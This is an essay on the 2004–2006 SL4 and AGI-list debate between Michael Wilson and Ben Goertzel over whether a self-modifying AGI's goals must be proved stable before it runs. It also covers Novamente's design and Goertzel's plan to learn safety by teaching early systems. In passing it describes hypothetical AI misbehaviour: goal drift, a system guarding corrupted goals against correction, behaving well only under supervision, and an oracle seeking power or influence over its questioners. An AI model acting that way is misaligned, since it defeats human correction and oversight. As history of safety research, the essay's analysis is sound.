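# Michael Wilson and Ben Goertzel on the Danger of Novamente-Style AGI, 2004–2006

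## The two men, the mailing lists and the Novamente design

In the mid-2000s Michael Wilson and Ben Goertzel argued on public mailing lists about how to safely build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can learn and reason across many domains, as people do. Wilson, a British software engineer, wanted a complete technical argument that the machine's goals would stay within set bounds before anyone ran it. Goertzel was already building an AGI design called Novamente, and he expected to learn how to make such a mind safe by building and teaching early versions of it.

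Mainstream AI research took little interest in general intelligence. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel classed the "vast bulk" of the field as narrow AI, meaning programs that specialize in one task, such as playing chess, diagnosing illness or proving theorems. People who wanted to build a general mind found each other online, and much of what they wrote was about one small American charity.

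### The Singularity Institute and Wilson's place in it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in July 2000. That date comes from the autumn 2005 version of the institute's Wikipedia article, which a blog copied under the title *Yudkowsky* (2005). The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, after its 2012 conference, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

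The institute's purpose was Friendly AI, its name for an advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* gave the idea a book-length treatment in 2001. Much of the work concerned the goal system, the part of an AI's design that determines what it tries to bring about. The institute emphasized this part because it expected the first AGI to be a seed AI, one that repeatedly improves its own design and so might rewrite its goals too. An early announcement on the Foresight Institute's news site described seed AI as AI designed for self-understanding and self-modification.

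Participants on the lists already disagreed about the speed of "takeoff", their word for the rise of an AI from roughly human ability to far greater ability. In May 2003 Goertzel divided them into two camps. One thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely, through a radical insight in design and a lucky run of self-improvement in one system. The other expected a soft takeoff, in which true AI arrives gradually. Hibbard (2003), a critic of the institute's safety analysis, quoted Goertzel's passage on SL4.

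In the SIAI's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, executive director Tyler Emerson announced an upcoming software project to build the world's first AGI, a Friendly seed AI (Emerson, 2004). He said the institute would start no project that might threaten human existence until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. He reported that the design framework was nearly complete but that the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work. The same bulletin asked for major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, all of it for Yudkowsky's "subsistence salary".

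That bulletin lists Wilson as a one-time donor of $200. Emerson also reported two confirmed members of the development team but named only Yudkowsky. The other may well have been Wilson, since the Wikipedia article says the institute announced him as an Associate Researcher two weeks later, on 1 June 2004, making him its second official researcher after Yudkowsky. No announcement from the institute itself has been found, so the article is the only source found for the title. The article's dates match the bulletin's fairly well where both cover the same event. They give the same day for Michael Anissimov's appointment as advocacy director and differ by a week on Emerson's own appointment.

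Wilson's posts fit the title, but they also show that he was an insider with his own views and line of research. In *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (Wilson, 2005), he offered to clarify "my (and to a lesser extent, the SIAI's) position". He backed Yudkowsky's work on how to verify an AI's goals but was "quite skeptical" of Yudkowsky's ideas about what those goals should be. He added that neither Yudkowsky nor the institute had done much on tractability, the question of whether a verifiable design could run on real hardware, and gave this as the main reason he was working on it himself. Yudkowsky's statements therefore can't be assumed to represent Wilson's views, or Wilson's to represent Yudkowsky's.

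The posts contain little about Wilson's working life. Corwin (2005), in *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, quotes him as claiming a reasonable amount of experience in commercial software, "leading and following". In the same passage, Wilson doubted that a large team could design an AGI. He wrote that he had tried designing one collaboratively and that it did not work for anything nontrivial. He thought the first AGI might well come from "one mad genius" with a staff of implementers. Later, on a list devoted to AGI, he signed himself Director of Research and Development at Bitphase AI Ltd and reported some modest success in using narrow AI to help develop AGI designs and theories of Friendliness.

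### Goertzel before and during Novamente

Goertzel had tried building AI with a large team. He took a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in 1989, according to his curriculum vitae (Goertzel, 2021). In 1997 he began building AI software at Webmind, where he was founder and chief technology officer. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel* puts Webmind's staff at more than 120. In *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) wrote that he and his colleagues had turned a promising but incomplete mathematical design for "real AI" into a detailed software design and had written a large amount of the code. He later thought they had made the system too complicated. With Novamente he looked for the simplest design from which the various phenomena of mind would emerge.

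Goertzel ran Novamente LLC from 2001 to 2011. *Ben Goertzel*, a profile published with an October 2007 interview, describes the company as building applications that answer questions in ordinary language. He also oversaw Biomind, which licensed software for analysing biological data to an institute of the US National Institutes of Health.

The profile also lists Goertzel as Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, which may surprise readers of the 2005 exchanges. He had been on friendly terms with the institute long before that. While still at Webmind, he endorsed *Creating Friendly AI*, calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. He and the institute agreed that AGI was possible and that it could go badly wrong, but they disagreed about the order of work. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, February 2004) discussed the ethics of creating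 AGIs. Goertzel planned to build modest ones first and learn from them.

### How Novamente worked

*The Hidden Pattern* (Goertzel, 2006) discusses Novamente throughout and makes the outline of its design clear, but leaves most of the technical detail to two other books that Goertzel was still writing. Novamente stored all its knowledge in a single network. Nodes could represent objects, categories, words, actions or goals, and links represented relations between nodes, for instance that balls are a kind of toy or that one event tends to follow another.

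Each node and link had a truth value and an attention value. The truth value recorded how probable the statement was and how much evidence supported it, which distinguished a probability based on two observations from the same probability based on two thousand. The attention value recorded the item's current importance, which determined its share of processor time, and its likely long-term importance, which determined whether it stayed in memory.

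Two main learning processes worked on this network. Probabilistic inference derived new links from old ones and calculated their truth values. Evolutionary program learning produced small programs, for acting or for recognising patterns, by generating many candidates, scoring them and breeding from the best. Novamente's version fitted a statistical model to the features that the better candidates shared and drew the next generation from that model, rather than relying on random mutation alone. Both processes put their results back into the network, where each could use the other's.

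For example, suppose Novamente controls one figure in a simulated world and a teacher controls another. The teacher throws a ball, says "fetch", and gives a reward if Novamente's figure brings the ball back. The system records nodes for the ball, the word and the teacher, and links for the order of events. The reward raises the attention values of whatever was active just before it.

The figure has never carried this ball. The network does hold a link from balls to small, light things, with probability 0.9, and another from small, light things to things the figure can carry, with probability 0.8. Write A for balls, B for small, light things and C for things the figure can carry. If learning that something is a ball adds nothing about whether the figure can carry it once its size and weight are known, then

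$$P(C|A) = P(C|B)\,P(B|A) + P(C|\neg B)\,(1 - P(B|A)).$$

The network stores no value for $P(C|\neg B)$, but it can work one out from how common the two categories are:

$$P(C|\neg B) = \frac{P(C) - P(B)\,P(C|B)}{1 - P(B)}.$$

If half of all objects are small and light, and the figure can carry half of all objects, this comes to (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5, or 0.2. The probability that the figure can carry the ball is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. The new link gets that probability and a low weight of evidence, because it was inferred and hasn't been tested.

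That is enough to make the attempt worthwhile, so the system begins program learning. One early candidate program makes the agent walk to the teacher with empty hands, and another makes it pick up the wrong object. The candidates that score slightly better all make the agent grab something before turning back. The statistical model captures this pattern, and later generations contain more programs that follow it. Eventually one program makes the agent go to the ball, grasp it, return and let go. The system stores this program as a node and links it to the word "fetch" and to the reward. Each success adds evidence for these links. When the teacher throws a stick, the system can use inference to apply the same behavior, because its network already records the ball and the stick as similar.

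An engineer could inspect any one of those links and say what it meant, but Goertzel expected more from the system's emergent structures. In a talk that a Terasem journal printed in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) said the approach was unique in its attention to the emergent structures of intelligence. He named the self, free will and reflective awareness, and said he had spent a lot of time working out in theory how they could arise from Novamente's lower-level learning and knowledge representation. A self would form, without being programmed in, as the network accumulated patterns about the body it controlled, its own habits and people's responses to it.

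Wilson quoted Goertzel's definition of emergence at the head of the September 2005 post. Under that definition, an unpredictable emergent phenomenon is a behaviour of the whole system that one could in principle predict from the behaviour of the parts, though the calculation is extremely hard in practice. If Novamente's self was to be emergent in that sense, its makers could not expect to calculate beforehand what sort of self it would be, and would have to run the system to find out. Goertzel saw this as a reason to start with small, teachable versions. It was a serious difficulty for anyone who wanted assurance about the system's goals before the first run, though a narrower one than it may seem, since an unpredictable self need not mean an unpredictable goal system.

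Goertzel (2005), in *A General Theory of the Development of Forms*, called the high-level design basically complete and stable that December, although he was still writing it up. His team was coding and testing it piece by piece. Wilson and Goertzel were therefore arguing about a plan and a partial program, with no existing general intelligence to use as evidence.

### The lists and what survives of the exchange

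Most of the surviving argument took place on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had started on advanced AI and its consequences. The name is short for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling a view of the future is. Members used the scale to keep discussion on topic, and in one post Wilson dismissed a question about the legal effects of AI as "an SL3- topic". The AGI list was more practical. The Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, which Goertzel chaired, sponsored it. Threads crossed between the two lists. When Goertzel (2004) wrote to SL4 that October about a conference on human-level AI, the subject line still had the AGI list's tag. Other remarks began on smaller lists and survive because somebody quoted them.

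The closest Wilson and Goertzel came to a formal debate was Wilson's reply to Goertzel of 20 September 2005, which sets out Wilson's position in twelve numbered points. It came late in a long quarrel over whether general intelligence needs "complex" dynamics, whose overall behaviour no one can work out from the local rules. Richard Loosemore argued most forcefully that it does, and later collected his arguments in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006). Wilson opened by saying that the debate had passed the point of diminishing returns. He then condemned building an AGI through emergence together with brute force, neuroscience or luck as "a /really bad idea/", but did not mention Novamente.

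Wilson doesn't name Novamente in his other known posts either. In October 2004, in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, Wilson (2004) wrote that anyone who used directed evolution to fill in an AGI would "hopelessly break" whatever Friendliness system it had. This criticism is relevant to designs that use evolutionary learning, but Wilson didn't direct it at any particular project. A year later, in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, Wilson (2005) responded to Loosemore's suggestion of putting different motivational systems into small artificial minds and watching them interact in virtual worlds. He compared this to the experiments on goal systems that "Ben has historically been in favour of", and called it "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic". In the same message he conceded that Goertzel had arguably already developed a flexible "AI substrate", probably a reference to Novamente's software.

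Wilson does not name Novamente in any post found so far, though a fuller search of the two archives might find one where he does. The best-known remark against the system is Yudkowsky's, from January 2005. Calling Wilson a critic of Novamente is therefore an inference from his objections to certain ways of building an AGI, some of which Novamente used. The inference is reasonable for evolutionary learning and for experiments on goal systems. It is weaker for the design as a whole, because Novamente also relied on probabilistic reasoning, which Wilson favoured.

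Wilson's undated post to the AGI list is another reason for care. In it he judged hybrid approaches, "what Ben's probably envisioning", almost certainly better than theories based on emergence, though he still thought full proof would be better if anyone could get it. A hybrid approach, as he meant it, would establish safety by using provable constraints to narrow down what the AGI might do, then calculating, perhaps with the help of experiments, that it would probably stay Friendly. He was therefore ranking Goertzel's approach above the emergence-based approach he had condemned in September 2005, but his "probably" suggests that he was guessing at what Goertzel had in mind.

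## Wilson's argument from theory: goals must be verified before the system runs

Wilson demanded proof because he thought the goals of a mind that can rewrite itself will evolve in highly unpredictable ways unless its designers strongly constrain them (Wilson, 2005, *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*). He added that people who are confident something will work but have no technical argument for why are usually wrong. So if an AGI has to be Friendly, its designers must be able to predict something about it, and a feeling that the design is sound is not enough.

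The required prediction is quite narrow. Wilson asked that the "optimisation targets" of the whole system, meaning the outcomes it works to bring about, stay within a certain region. He agreed that predicting much more than that would be impossible. Similarly, a chess program's developer usually can't foresee its moves but knows they will be aimed at winning.

Wilson put the requirement in words, but symbols make its appeal clearer. Let $g_t$ be the system's goals after $t$ rounds of self-modification, and let $R$ be the region of acceptable goals. The designers have to show that

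$$g_0 \in R \quad\text{and}\quad g_t \in R \Rightarrow g_{t+1} \in R \ \text{ for every } t.$$

If both parts hold, the goals stay in $R$ no matter how often the system rewrites itself. A single argument, which Wilson called strong verification, would then cover a takeoff of any length, including the stages when no human could follow what the system was doing.

Both of his premises needed more support than he gave them. He credited the first to "analysis" that he didn't set out. It also implies danger only if $R$ is a small target, since unpredictable goals might be harmless. Wilson evidently thought the target was small, because he expected an AGI built through emergence to be hostile to human goals and morals. The history of engineering gives the second premise mixed support. People built useful steam engines before anyone had a good theory of heat, and they learned from the boilers that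 burst. That method depends on surviving the failures. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Wilson (2004) expected nothing to follow a failed AGI project except "a brief moment of terror, or more likely confusion".

### Structure, content and clean causes

Wilson distinguished Friendliness structure, the problem of holding an AI's goals in place, from Friendliness content, the problem of what the goals should be. Roughly, choosing $R$ is a matter of content, and showing that the goals stay in $R$ is a matter of structure. The terms very likely come from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which divided the work in three. Content meant getting a particular decision right, acquisition meant building an AI that can learn Friendliness, and structure meant building one that wants to learn it.

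The division allowed Wilson to back Yudkowsky's work on structure while doubting his ideas about content. It also meant that agreement about values couldn't settle the dispute with Goertzel. Wilson listed "joy, choice and growth" as one example of content, probably referring to the values Goertzel had proposed in his 2004 essay on the ethics of AGI. Someone could accept all of those values and still ask what would keep a self-modifying machine pursuing them.

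Wilson was even willing to experiment with the content of an AI's goals. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI work out humanity's "collective volition", roughly what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Wilson suspected that an AI doing this would need a lot of trial runs and feedback from its programmers.

Wilson thought verification could work only if an AI reasoned consistently by the rules of probability "from the ground up" and was "causally clean". He didn't define "causally clean", but in 2001 Yudkowsky had defined a "cleanly causal goal system" as one that contains only decisions, beliefs and top-level goals. Anything else such an AI seems to want is a belief about what leads to those goals.

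In Yudkowsky's example, an action has a net desirability of 14.81 and an event has an 83% chance of leading to it, so the event's desirability is 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the action's desirability later drops to 10.06, the event's drops to 8.35 without anyone adjusting it. If the action became worthless, so would the event. An intermediate goal therefore loses its value once it stops serving its purpose, and an engineer can tell what the system is pursuing from its top-level goals and beliefs alone. Wilson probably meant something broader, because he was describing the structure of the whole AI.

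### Two senses of "probabilistic"

Wilson objected to probabilistic methods but recommended probabilistic logic, and he apologised for the "annoying terminology conflict". By probabilistic methods he meant problem-solving techniques that don't reliably obey constraints, or that can't guarantee a minimum performance by the standards of ideal decision-making. Probabilistic logic is reasoning with degrees of belief according to the rules of probability. He compared the two to soft and hard real-time software. Hard real-time software, such as a car's airbag controller, has to meet every deadline, while soft real-time software, such as a video player, can miss one occasionally.

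Novamente's fetch lesson included an example of each. The system inferred a probability of 0.74 that its figure could carry the ball. That number expressed uncertainty about the ball, but the program's own behaviour was perfectly regular, since anyone who knew the inputs and the rule could have calculated the same result. The evolutionary search for a fetching program was different. If the teacher happened to stand by the door in every trial, a program that carried the ball to the teacher and one that carried it to the door would earn identical scores, and nothing in the search would favour the first. The two programs would behave differently once the teacher stood somewhere else. This hardly matters with a ball, but if evolution is shaping the AI's goals, its makers may not know what those goals are.

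Wilson had found the restriction painful himself. Every powerful technique he knew, including improved genetic algorithms and neural networks that change their own wiring, was difficult or impossible to use under it. After some research he came to believe that all of them had acceptable and even superior replacements, but he offered this only as "a personal opinion". This is the weakest point in his case, because he was asking others for technical arguments and had published none for the claim that a verifiable AGI could run on real hardware.

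### Applying the test to Novamente

Wilson left no known assessment of Novamente by these criteria, but they aren't hard to apply. Its probabilistic inference meets them best, though perhaps not fully. The calculation about the ball was valid only if being a ball made no difference once size and weight were known. Wherever a simplifying assumption like that is false, the system's beliefs will differ from an ideal reasoner's, and Wilson wanted no such differences at any level.

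Evolutionary program learning fails the requirement outright, and the attention values look nearly as bad. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, called the process that sets them "nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation". In a nonlinear system, a small change can have a large effect later. Because rewards also fed into these values, an activity with a long history of reward could keep receiving processor time after it was no longer needed. A causally clean design rules this out. Attention also determined which inferences the system made, so sound rules of inference did not guarantee that it would draw an important conclusion in time. The same chapter covers "adaptive self-modification", which would carry any such fault into later versions.

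If a system learns through evolution what counts as a person or as harm, what a goal node refers to can change even if the node itself does not. This limits an answer Goertzel could have given, that the top-level goals can sit in fixed nodes that no learning process may touch, so that evolution supplies only the means. Wilson had some sympathy with this kind of division. In his undated post on hybrid approaches, he wrote that informal techniques are much easier to make safe in local inference and learning than in the mechanisms that control an AI.

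### Evolution and cheap computing power

Wilson said in October 2004 that directed evolution would wreck an AGI's Friendliness system. He was replying to Randall Randall, who assumed that the first general optimiser would need some sort of genetic algorithm. Wilson expected builders to write the learning engine and a little of its "inductive bias" (the built-in assumptions that let a learner generalise from limited data) by hand, then leave evolution to supply the rest. Since they considered this a good idea, he thought any Friendliness system they built was probably broken already.

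He argued that the problem would get worse because genetic algorithms (GAs) let a builder "trade gigaflops for programmer time and understanding". The better the hardware, the less anyone has to understand to produce a dangerous AI. He feared that with molecular-scale computers, the world might end at any moment through "hopeful fools messing about with GAs in their basement".

Extra computing power makes it easier to find a working system by search, but it doesn't reveal the resulting system's goals. More power would also help Wilson, who thought verification was probably possible with unlimited computing power and saw tractability as the open question. But a careful builder would still need the theory, while a careless one could use a faster machine immediately. By this argument, Wilson had to finish his research before computers became fast enough for careless builders to succeed. The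 argument also gives some support to Goertzel's wish to start early, since a competent team working on slow machines is better than an incompetent one working on fast machines.

### How errors compound

In the undated post, Wilson gives his clearest reason for distrusting anything short of proof. Matt Mahoney had objected that even a hybrid of proof and probability was risky, because each AGI in the sequence must build a better one without making a mistake. Wilson agreed that seed AI is "inherently risky" and said that one can only compare levels of risk. He wrote that any nontrivial uncertainty that compounds from one self-modification to the next will soon make a probabilistic safety case useless during a takeoff. He added that people are bad at this sort of reasoning, even with formal probability theory to help them. Because the post is undated, we can't tell from it whether his views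 softened or hardened after September 2005.

He gave no figures, but some invented ones illustrate the point. If step $k$ has a probability $p_k$ of spoiling the goals, and the steps are independent, then

$$P(\text{goals intact after } n \text{ steps}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-p_k).$$

With a 1% chance of error at every step, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. If the chance of error starts at 1% and halves at each step, the chance of survival stays at about 98% however long the process runs. The chance of survival falls towards zero unless the error probabilities add up to a finite total. If they shrink more slowly, from 1% to 1/2%, 1/3% and so on, the chance of survival is still about 95% after 100 steps but eventually approaches zero.

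Wilson's conclusion therefore holds only if errors arise afresh at each step, the system doesn't repair them, and their rate doesn't fall quickly. If all the risk lies in a single flaw that the design either has or lacks, a 1% risk remains 1% after any number of steps. This is an advantage of proof, because a mistake in a general proof is a single flaw, so doubt about the proof doesn't compound with each step. A later critique of the institute, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, raised the possibility that a Friendliness proof might be wrong, and added that any working AGI would stray far from its mathematical origins. Wilson seems to have foreseen some of this, since he wanted provable Friendliness with "many layers of redundancy".

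The optimistic argument depends on each version of the system being much better than the last at keeping its goals. There is some reason to expect this, since a more intelligent programmer should make fewer mistakes. Yudkowsky relied on a similar idea in 2001, when he called programmer error nearly certain and asked for an architecture that could recover from it. Wilson's reservation was that an AGI can correct a flaw in its makers' theory only if it has an accurate description of what the theory was meant to achieve.

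Another reason for optimism is Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument, summarised in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), that an intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. But a system whose goals have already gone wrong would have the same motive to protect them from correction. Everitt and colleagues also raise the possibility that a highly intelligent system would swap its goals for easier ones.

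No one in 2005 could say which error curve was right. Goertzel later complained in *Goals That Grow Back* that such arguments concern agents nobody has built and properties nobody can measure, so careful people can disagree for decades.

### Emergence and randomness

Goertzel's side of the September 2005 exchange survives only in two passages that Wilson quoted. In the first, Goertzel defines unpredictable emergence. Behaviour that is only very hard to compute doesn't rule out a proof about goals. Wilson said he was happy to have any amount of emergence inside the bounds, though he expected less of it than most people supposed.

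In the second passage Goertzel wrote that intelligence with limited resources may intrinsically require stochastic algorithms, which make random choices. He called this a separate issue from emergence, because both stochastic and non-stochastic algorithms can produce emergence or fail to. He was right. Conway's Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, has no randomness but produces many surprises, while a program that estimates an average from random samples produces hardly any. Wilson agreed with Goertzel and added that randomness and emergence tend to go together in practice.

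Goertzel set aside a possibility that could have hurt Wilson's argument more than the point he pressed. If any intelligence that is feasible to run needs randomness, and randomness breaks constraints, then no verifiable AGI is feasible to run. But randomness doesn't always break constraints. Some common sorting programs choose at random how to divide up a list and still return it in the correct order every time, with only the running time varying. Wilson's definition excluded methods that fail to obey constraints, so a random search could pass his test if a reliable checker approved each result before the system used it. The hard part would be building a checker that can recognise a bad goal.

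Richard Loosemore disputed Wilson's claim that if rational components interact only in permitted ways, the combination will be rational too, at every scale. He replied that when people build systems out of many adaptive, interacting parts, the behaviour of the whole almost never resembles the rules of the parts. He said a Bayesian AGI whose global behaviour matched its local mechanisms would be a "freak" among such systems. He compared Wilson's hope to tiling a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which looks fine over a small area but fails over a large one. He concluded that seeking absolute guarantees of Friendliness was a waste of time, though he left room for "other indications". He granted that he had shown a strong presumption but nothing definitive.

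Loosemore's favourite example, Life, counts partly against him. He argued that no formula will ever yield all the patterns that arise in Life, but it is easy to prove that nothing in it can affect a cell more than $n$ squares away within $n$ steps, whatever patterns form. Wilson wanted a limit of that kind on behaviour, and did not try to predict the behaviour in detail. However, the limit in Life follows directly from the rule for a single cell, and nobody had shown that a limit on goals would follow from rules of inference. Wilson said he was working on a practical demonstration and that it would take some time.

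Neither Wilson nor the institute claimed that their approach was the only way to build an AGI, and he wrote that if it were, "we'd sleep a lot safer at night". He granted that the emergence-based route he condemned might succeed. He also agreed that if verification proved impossible, AGI development should go ahead with the best probabilistic methods available, perhaps after work on amplifying human intelligence. But he complained that people dismissed verification too early so that they could get on with "the 'fun stuff'". He didn't say how much failure would justify giving up, and without such a standard, people in Goertzel's and Wilson's positions could always disagree about whether that point had been reached.

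### Goertzel on goal drift

Three years later, Goertzel (2008) took up the problem himself in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*. He used "goal drift" to mean that an AGI repeatedly revises its code and, through inadvertent side effects, ends up with goals it didn't start with. This is the danger in Wilson's first premise. The paper is speculative, and Goertzel warned readers not to be fooled by the equations into thinking he had proved anything.

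The paper treats self-modification as a mapping from the current goals to the next ones, and examines the effect of applying it repeatedly. A goal such as "help people, and keep this goal" refers to itself, so Goertzel represented goals with hypersets, which unlike ordinary sets may contain themselves. He also suggested borrowing from the mathematics of iterated random functions. By a standard result in that field, repeated application settles into a stable pattern if the functions bring points closer together on average. Goertzel concluded that important humane goals "might plausibly be preserved", and that the severity of goal drift in practice was unresolved.

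But convergence alone doesn't ensure that the process remains in $R$ throughout, as Wilson's condition requires. In the standard result, the final pattern depends on the functions and not on the starting point, so a system could reliably converge on goals that its makers never chose.

Goertzel apparently considered giving the system an extra goal of keeping its concrete objectives, in case abandoning them ever looked deceptively attractive. Nick Tarleton objected in the comments under the post that if the programmers can foresee such situations, so can the system, and it can be wary of them without a new goal. He added that any extra goal that competes with helpfulness will reduce helpfulness. Tarleton thought that the best way to achieve a goal is nearly always to keep it, and asked why a system should keep a goal in the rare cases where dropping it would achieve it better. This is a good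 objection to the remedy, but it assumes that the system reasons well about its own future. Goertzel was worried about inadvertent change, which better motives don't prevent.

Goertzel was also less sure than Wilson that drift is a fault. In a post on play three days earlier, he described "subgoal alienation", in which a goal adopted as a means outlasts the original end. For example, people keep playing games that began as practice for something they no longer care about. A cleanly causal goal system would make this impossible. Goertzel allowed that designers might want to minimise it, but he also valued play for helping goal systems grow in unpredictable ways. Wilson's condition permits growth within the region $R$, so the two could have agreed on a large $R$, but not on growth without bounds set in advance.

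Goertzel kept returning to the problem. In March 2010, he proposed to start on "provably steadfast AGI" with theorems about systems that keep part of their program structure fixed, and then to relax that restriction (Goertzel 2010). In *GOLEM*, he argued informally that one design of this kind might keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence (Goertzel 2014). In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, he discussed separately how to keep goals stable and how to control how fast they change (Goertzel 2024).

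The result most relevant to Wilson's compounding argument is a sketch from June 2020, in which Goertzel (2020) concluded that, if the details held up, approximate goal preservation would be feasible for goals already fairly far along the path of repeated self-improvement. That resembles the case in which errors shrink, but it is little reason to think the first rewrites are safe. If the chance of error halves at every step, half of the total risk falls on the first rewrite and three quarters on the first two. Wilson most wanted a proof about those early rewrites, which are also the ones people have the best chance of watching, while the system is still weak enough for them to stop.

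## Goertzel's argument from experiment: learn safety by building and teaching early systems

Goertzel agreed that the behaviour of an AI's goal system under repeated self-modification was "basically unknown", as he put it in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. He saw this as a reason to start building, because he thought researchers could explore the question seriously only once they had fairly intelligent, self-modifying systems to experiment on.

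Goertzel had held much the same view in May 2002, when he wrote in an essay on AI morality that his ideas were highly speculative because no AGI existed yet. He thought it extremely likely that an AI built with Friendliness as its top goal would go astray through self-modification, while Yudkowsky apparently thought this fairly unlikely. Goertzel added that no one had a scientific or mathematical framework for working out the probability. When informed people's intuitions differ that much and there is no theory to settle the question, experiments are an obvious next step, provided they are safe.

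### What Goertzel expected to find

Goertzel wanted to test his hypothesis that abstract principles would survive self-modification better than specific rules such as "Don't kill humans". His preferred principle, Voluntary Joyous Growth, was to maximize happiness, growth and choice, where growth meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe.

Goertzel's reasoning relied on attractors, patterns that a changing system tends to settle into from many different starting points. He believed that joy, growth and choice were close to attractors found throughout nature, so an AI that started near them would probably stay there. A power-hungry AI might be an attractor too, but he guessed that few starting points led to it and that someone would probably have to program in the lust for power.

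This guess is one of the main points in dispute. If Goertzel was right, a mistake in an early system would rarely make it dangerous, so researchers could learn from their mistakes. Wilson thought an AGI built through emergence would be hostile by default. Neither man published an analysis to support his view.

Even if experiments confirmed the hypothesis, an AI could keep the wording of an abstract principle but change how it applied it. Voluntary Joyous Growth is especially vulnerable to this because its three values, joy, growth and choice, can conflict and have to be weighted. Goertzel acknowledged that joy and growth alone would permit an AI to painlessly replace unhappy minds with "better" ones. He added choice partly to discourage this, but said that free choice for everyone was not an absolute commandment. Human survival could therefore depend on the weights, which might drift while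 the principle's wording stayed the same.

### Teaching a young AI

Goertzel planned to instil values by combining some built-in principles with experiential learning, in which people teach an AI by interacting with it. He doubted that programmed rules would be enough. In 2002 he had warned that a complex, self-organizing system might delete its rules or reinterpret the words in them. His "baby AI" would learn from example and from scolding, and its teachers would spend a good part of their time examining and changing its internals. They would have to teach specific ethical rules as well as general principles, because a young mind can't learn from abstractions alone.

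Teaching Novamente has an advantage over raising a child because the teacher can inspect the system's internals. Suppose a teacher scolds Novamente's figure for snatching a ball from another player, and the snatching stops. The system may have linked the scolding to snatching, or only to snatching while the teacher is nearby. The figure would behave the same way in every supervised lesson, but a teacher who looked at the links could tell which one the system had learned. Inspection works less well for programs produced by evolutionary learning, which may be hard to interpret.

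Goertzel also wanted to build ethical principles into the architecture. For example, he proposed rewarding the processes that create concepts when a new concept contained a lot of new pattern or tended to make the system happy. He argued that Novamente already embodied the value of choice, because its mind consisted of many software agents that made their own choices within limits. These ideas are the least convincing part of his case, because letting software agents choose their next operation doesn't make the whole system respect people's choices, and rewarding the system's own happiness gives it no reason to promote anyone else's.

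### The order of work

Goertzel's sequence has to be pieced together from the 2004 essay and the talk printed in 2007. He would first build a system well below human level, then teach it in a simulated world, where mistakes would hurt no one. By the time of the talk, Novamente was controlling a humanoid figure in such a world. Goertzel described tasks such as fetch and object permanence (understanding that a hidden object still exists), but the work had just begun and the software still had bugs.

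The teachers would then observe the system's progress and revise the design where necessary. Goertzel measured progress by stages adapted from Jean Piaget, the psychologist of child development. The infantile stage comes first, followed by the concrete stage, in which the mind has a richer variety of mental representations and operations. At the formal stage it can reason abstractly and form hypotheses, and at the reflective stage it fully understands itself. Beyond that, an AI could completely modify its own mind, which no person can do. Goertzel wanted to be sure that the system had mastered each stage before it moved to the next.

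But the experiments he proposed in 2004 required "partially-self-modifying" systems, since a system that can't change itself provides little evidence about whether its goals would survive such changes. The two texts are consistent if limited self-modification comes early and complete self-modification comes last. For instance, an early system might be allowed to change its learning methods but not its goals. Goertzel didn't specify exactly where limited self-modification ends and complete self-modification begins, although much of the plan's safety depends on that boundary.

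After the experiments, Goertzel wanted researchers to present their findings to the public and educate as many people as possible about the choice ahead. If the dangers of self-modifying AGI seemed acceptable compared with other dangers, they should build it as fast as possible and teach it their ethics. If the dangers seemed "too scary", they should build a stable AI to police dangerous technology while research continued slowly. In either case, the last step was to hope for the best.

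### The oracle proposal

In *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity*, Goertzel made the more cautious suggestion that the first Novamente could be an oracle whose single top-level goal was to answer people's questions in the way that gave them the greatest understanding. He argued that this was reasonable because a software mind like Novamente has a better-defined goal system than a person. The essay's date is approximate because his website lists it among his *Essays* of 2005–2007, but that list also includes the February 2004 essay.

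An oracle has the advantage that people decide whether to act on its answers. They could ask it how to make the next system safe. But an oracle that tried hard enough to increase people's understanding might seek more computing power or more influence over what people asked.

Goertzel's 2007 talk also casts some doubt on how well defined the oracle's goals would be. He distinguished a system's explicit goals, which it thinks it is pursuing, from its implicit goals, which it acts as if it is pursuing. Novamente looked for patterns in its own activity and stored them as new concepts. If it often used its nodes for "cat", "mouse", "tail" and "furry" together, it would create a single node for cat-related things. Goertzel related this process to how a system might turn implicit goals into explicit ones. So the oracle could acquire goals that no programmer had written, and its makers would have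 to look beyond the top-level goal to find them.

### Why the plan needs time

*SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes Goertzel as writing in May 2003 that a soft takeoff allows many safeguards that a hard takeoff doesn't, including government regulation and careful peer review. He thought much of what the SIAI was saying applied more to a hard takeoff.

Goertzel's own method is another safeguard that takes time. If it takes three months to observe a system, find a fault and correct it, a five-year takeoff allows twenty rounds of correction, while a one-week takeoff allows none. Yet he predicted a "semi-hard" takeoff, not a soft one, and admitted that this "doesn't really bring much reassurance".

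Goertzel's best defence is that he meant to delay complete self-modification. Until then, human programmers would largely set the pace, and in 2007 he estimated that an artificial infant alone needed seven to ten person-years of programming and testing. So the experiments could go slowly even if the later takeoff was fast. This defence works only if rapid improvement requires self-modification and the builders can reliably prevent it.

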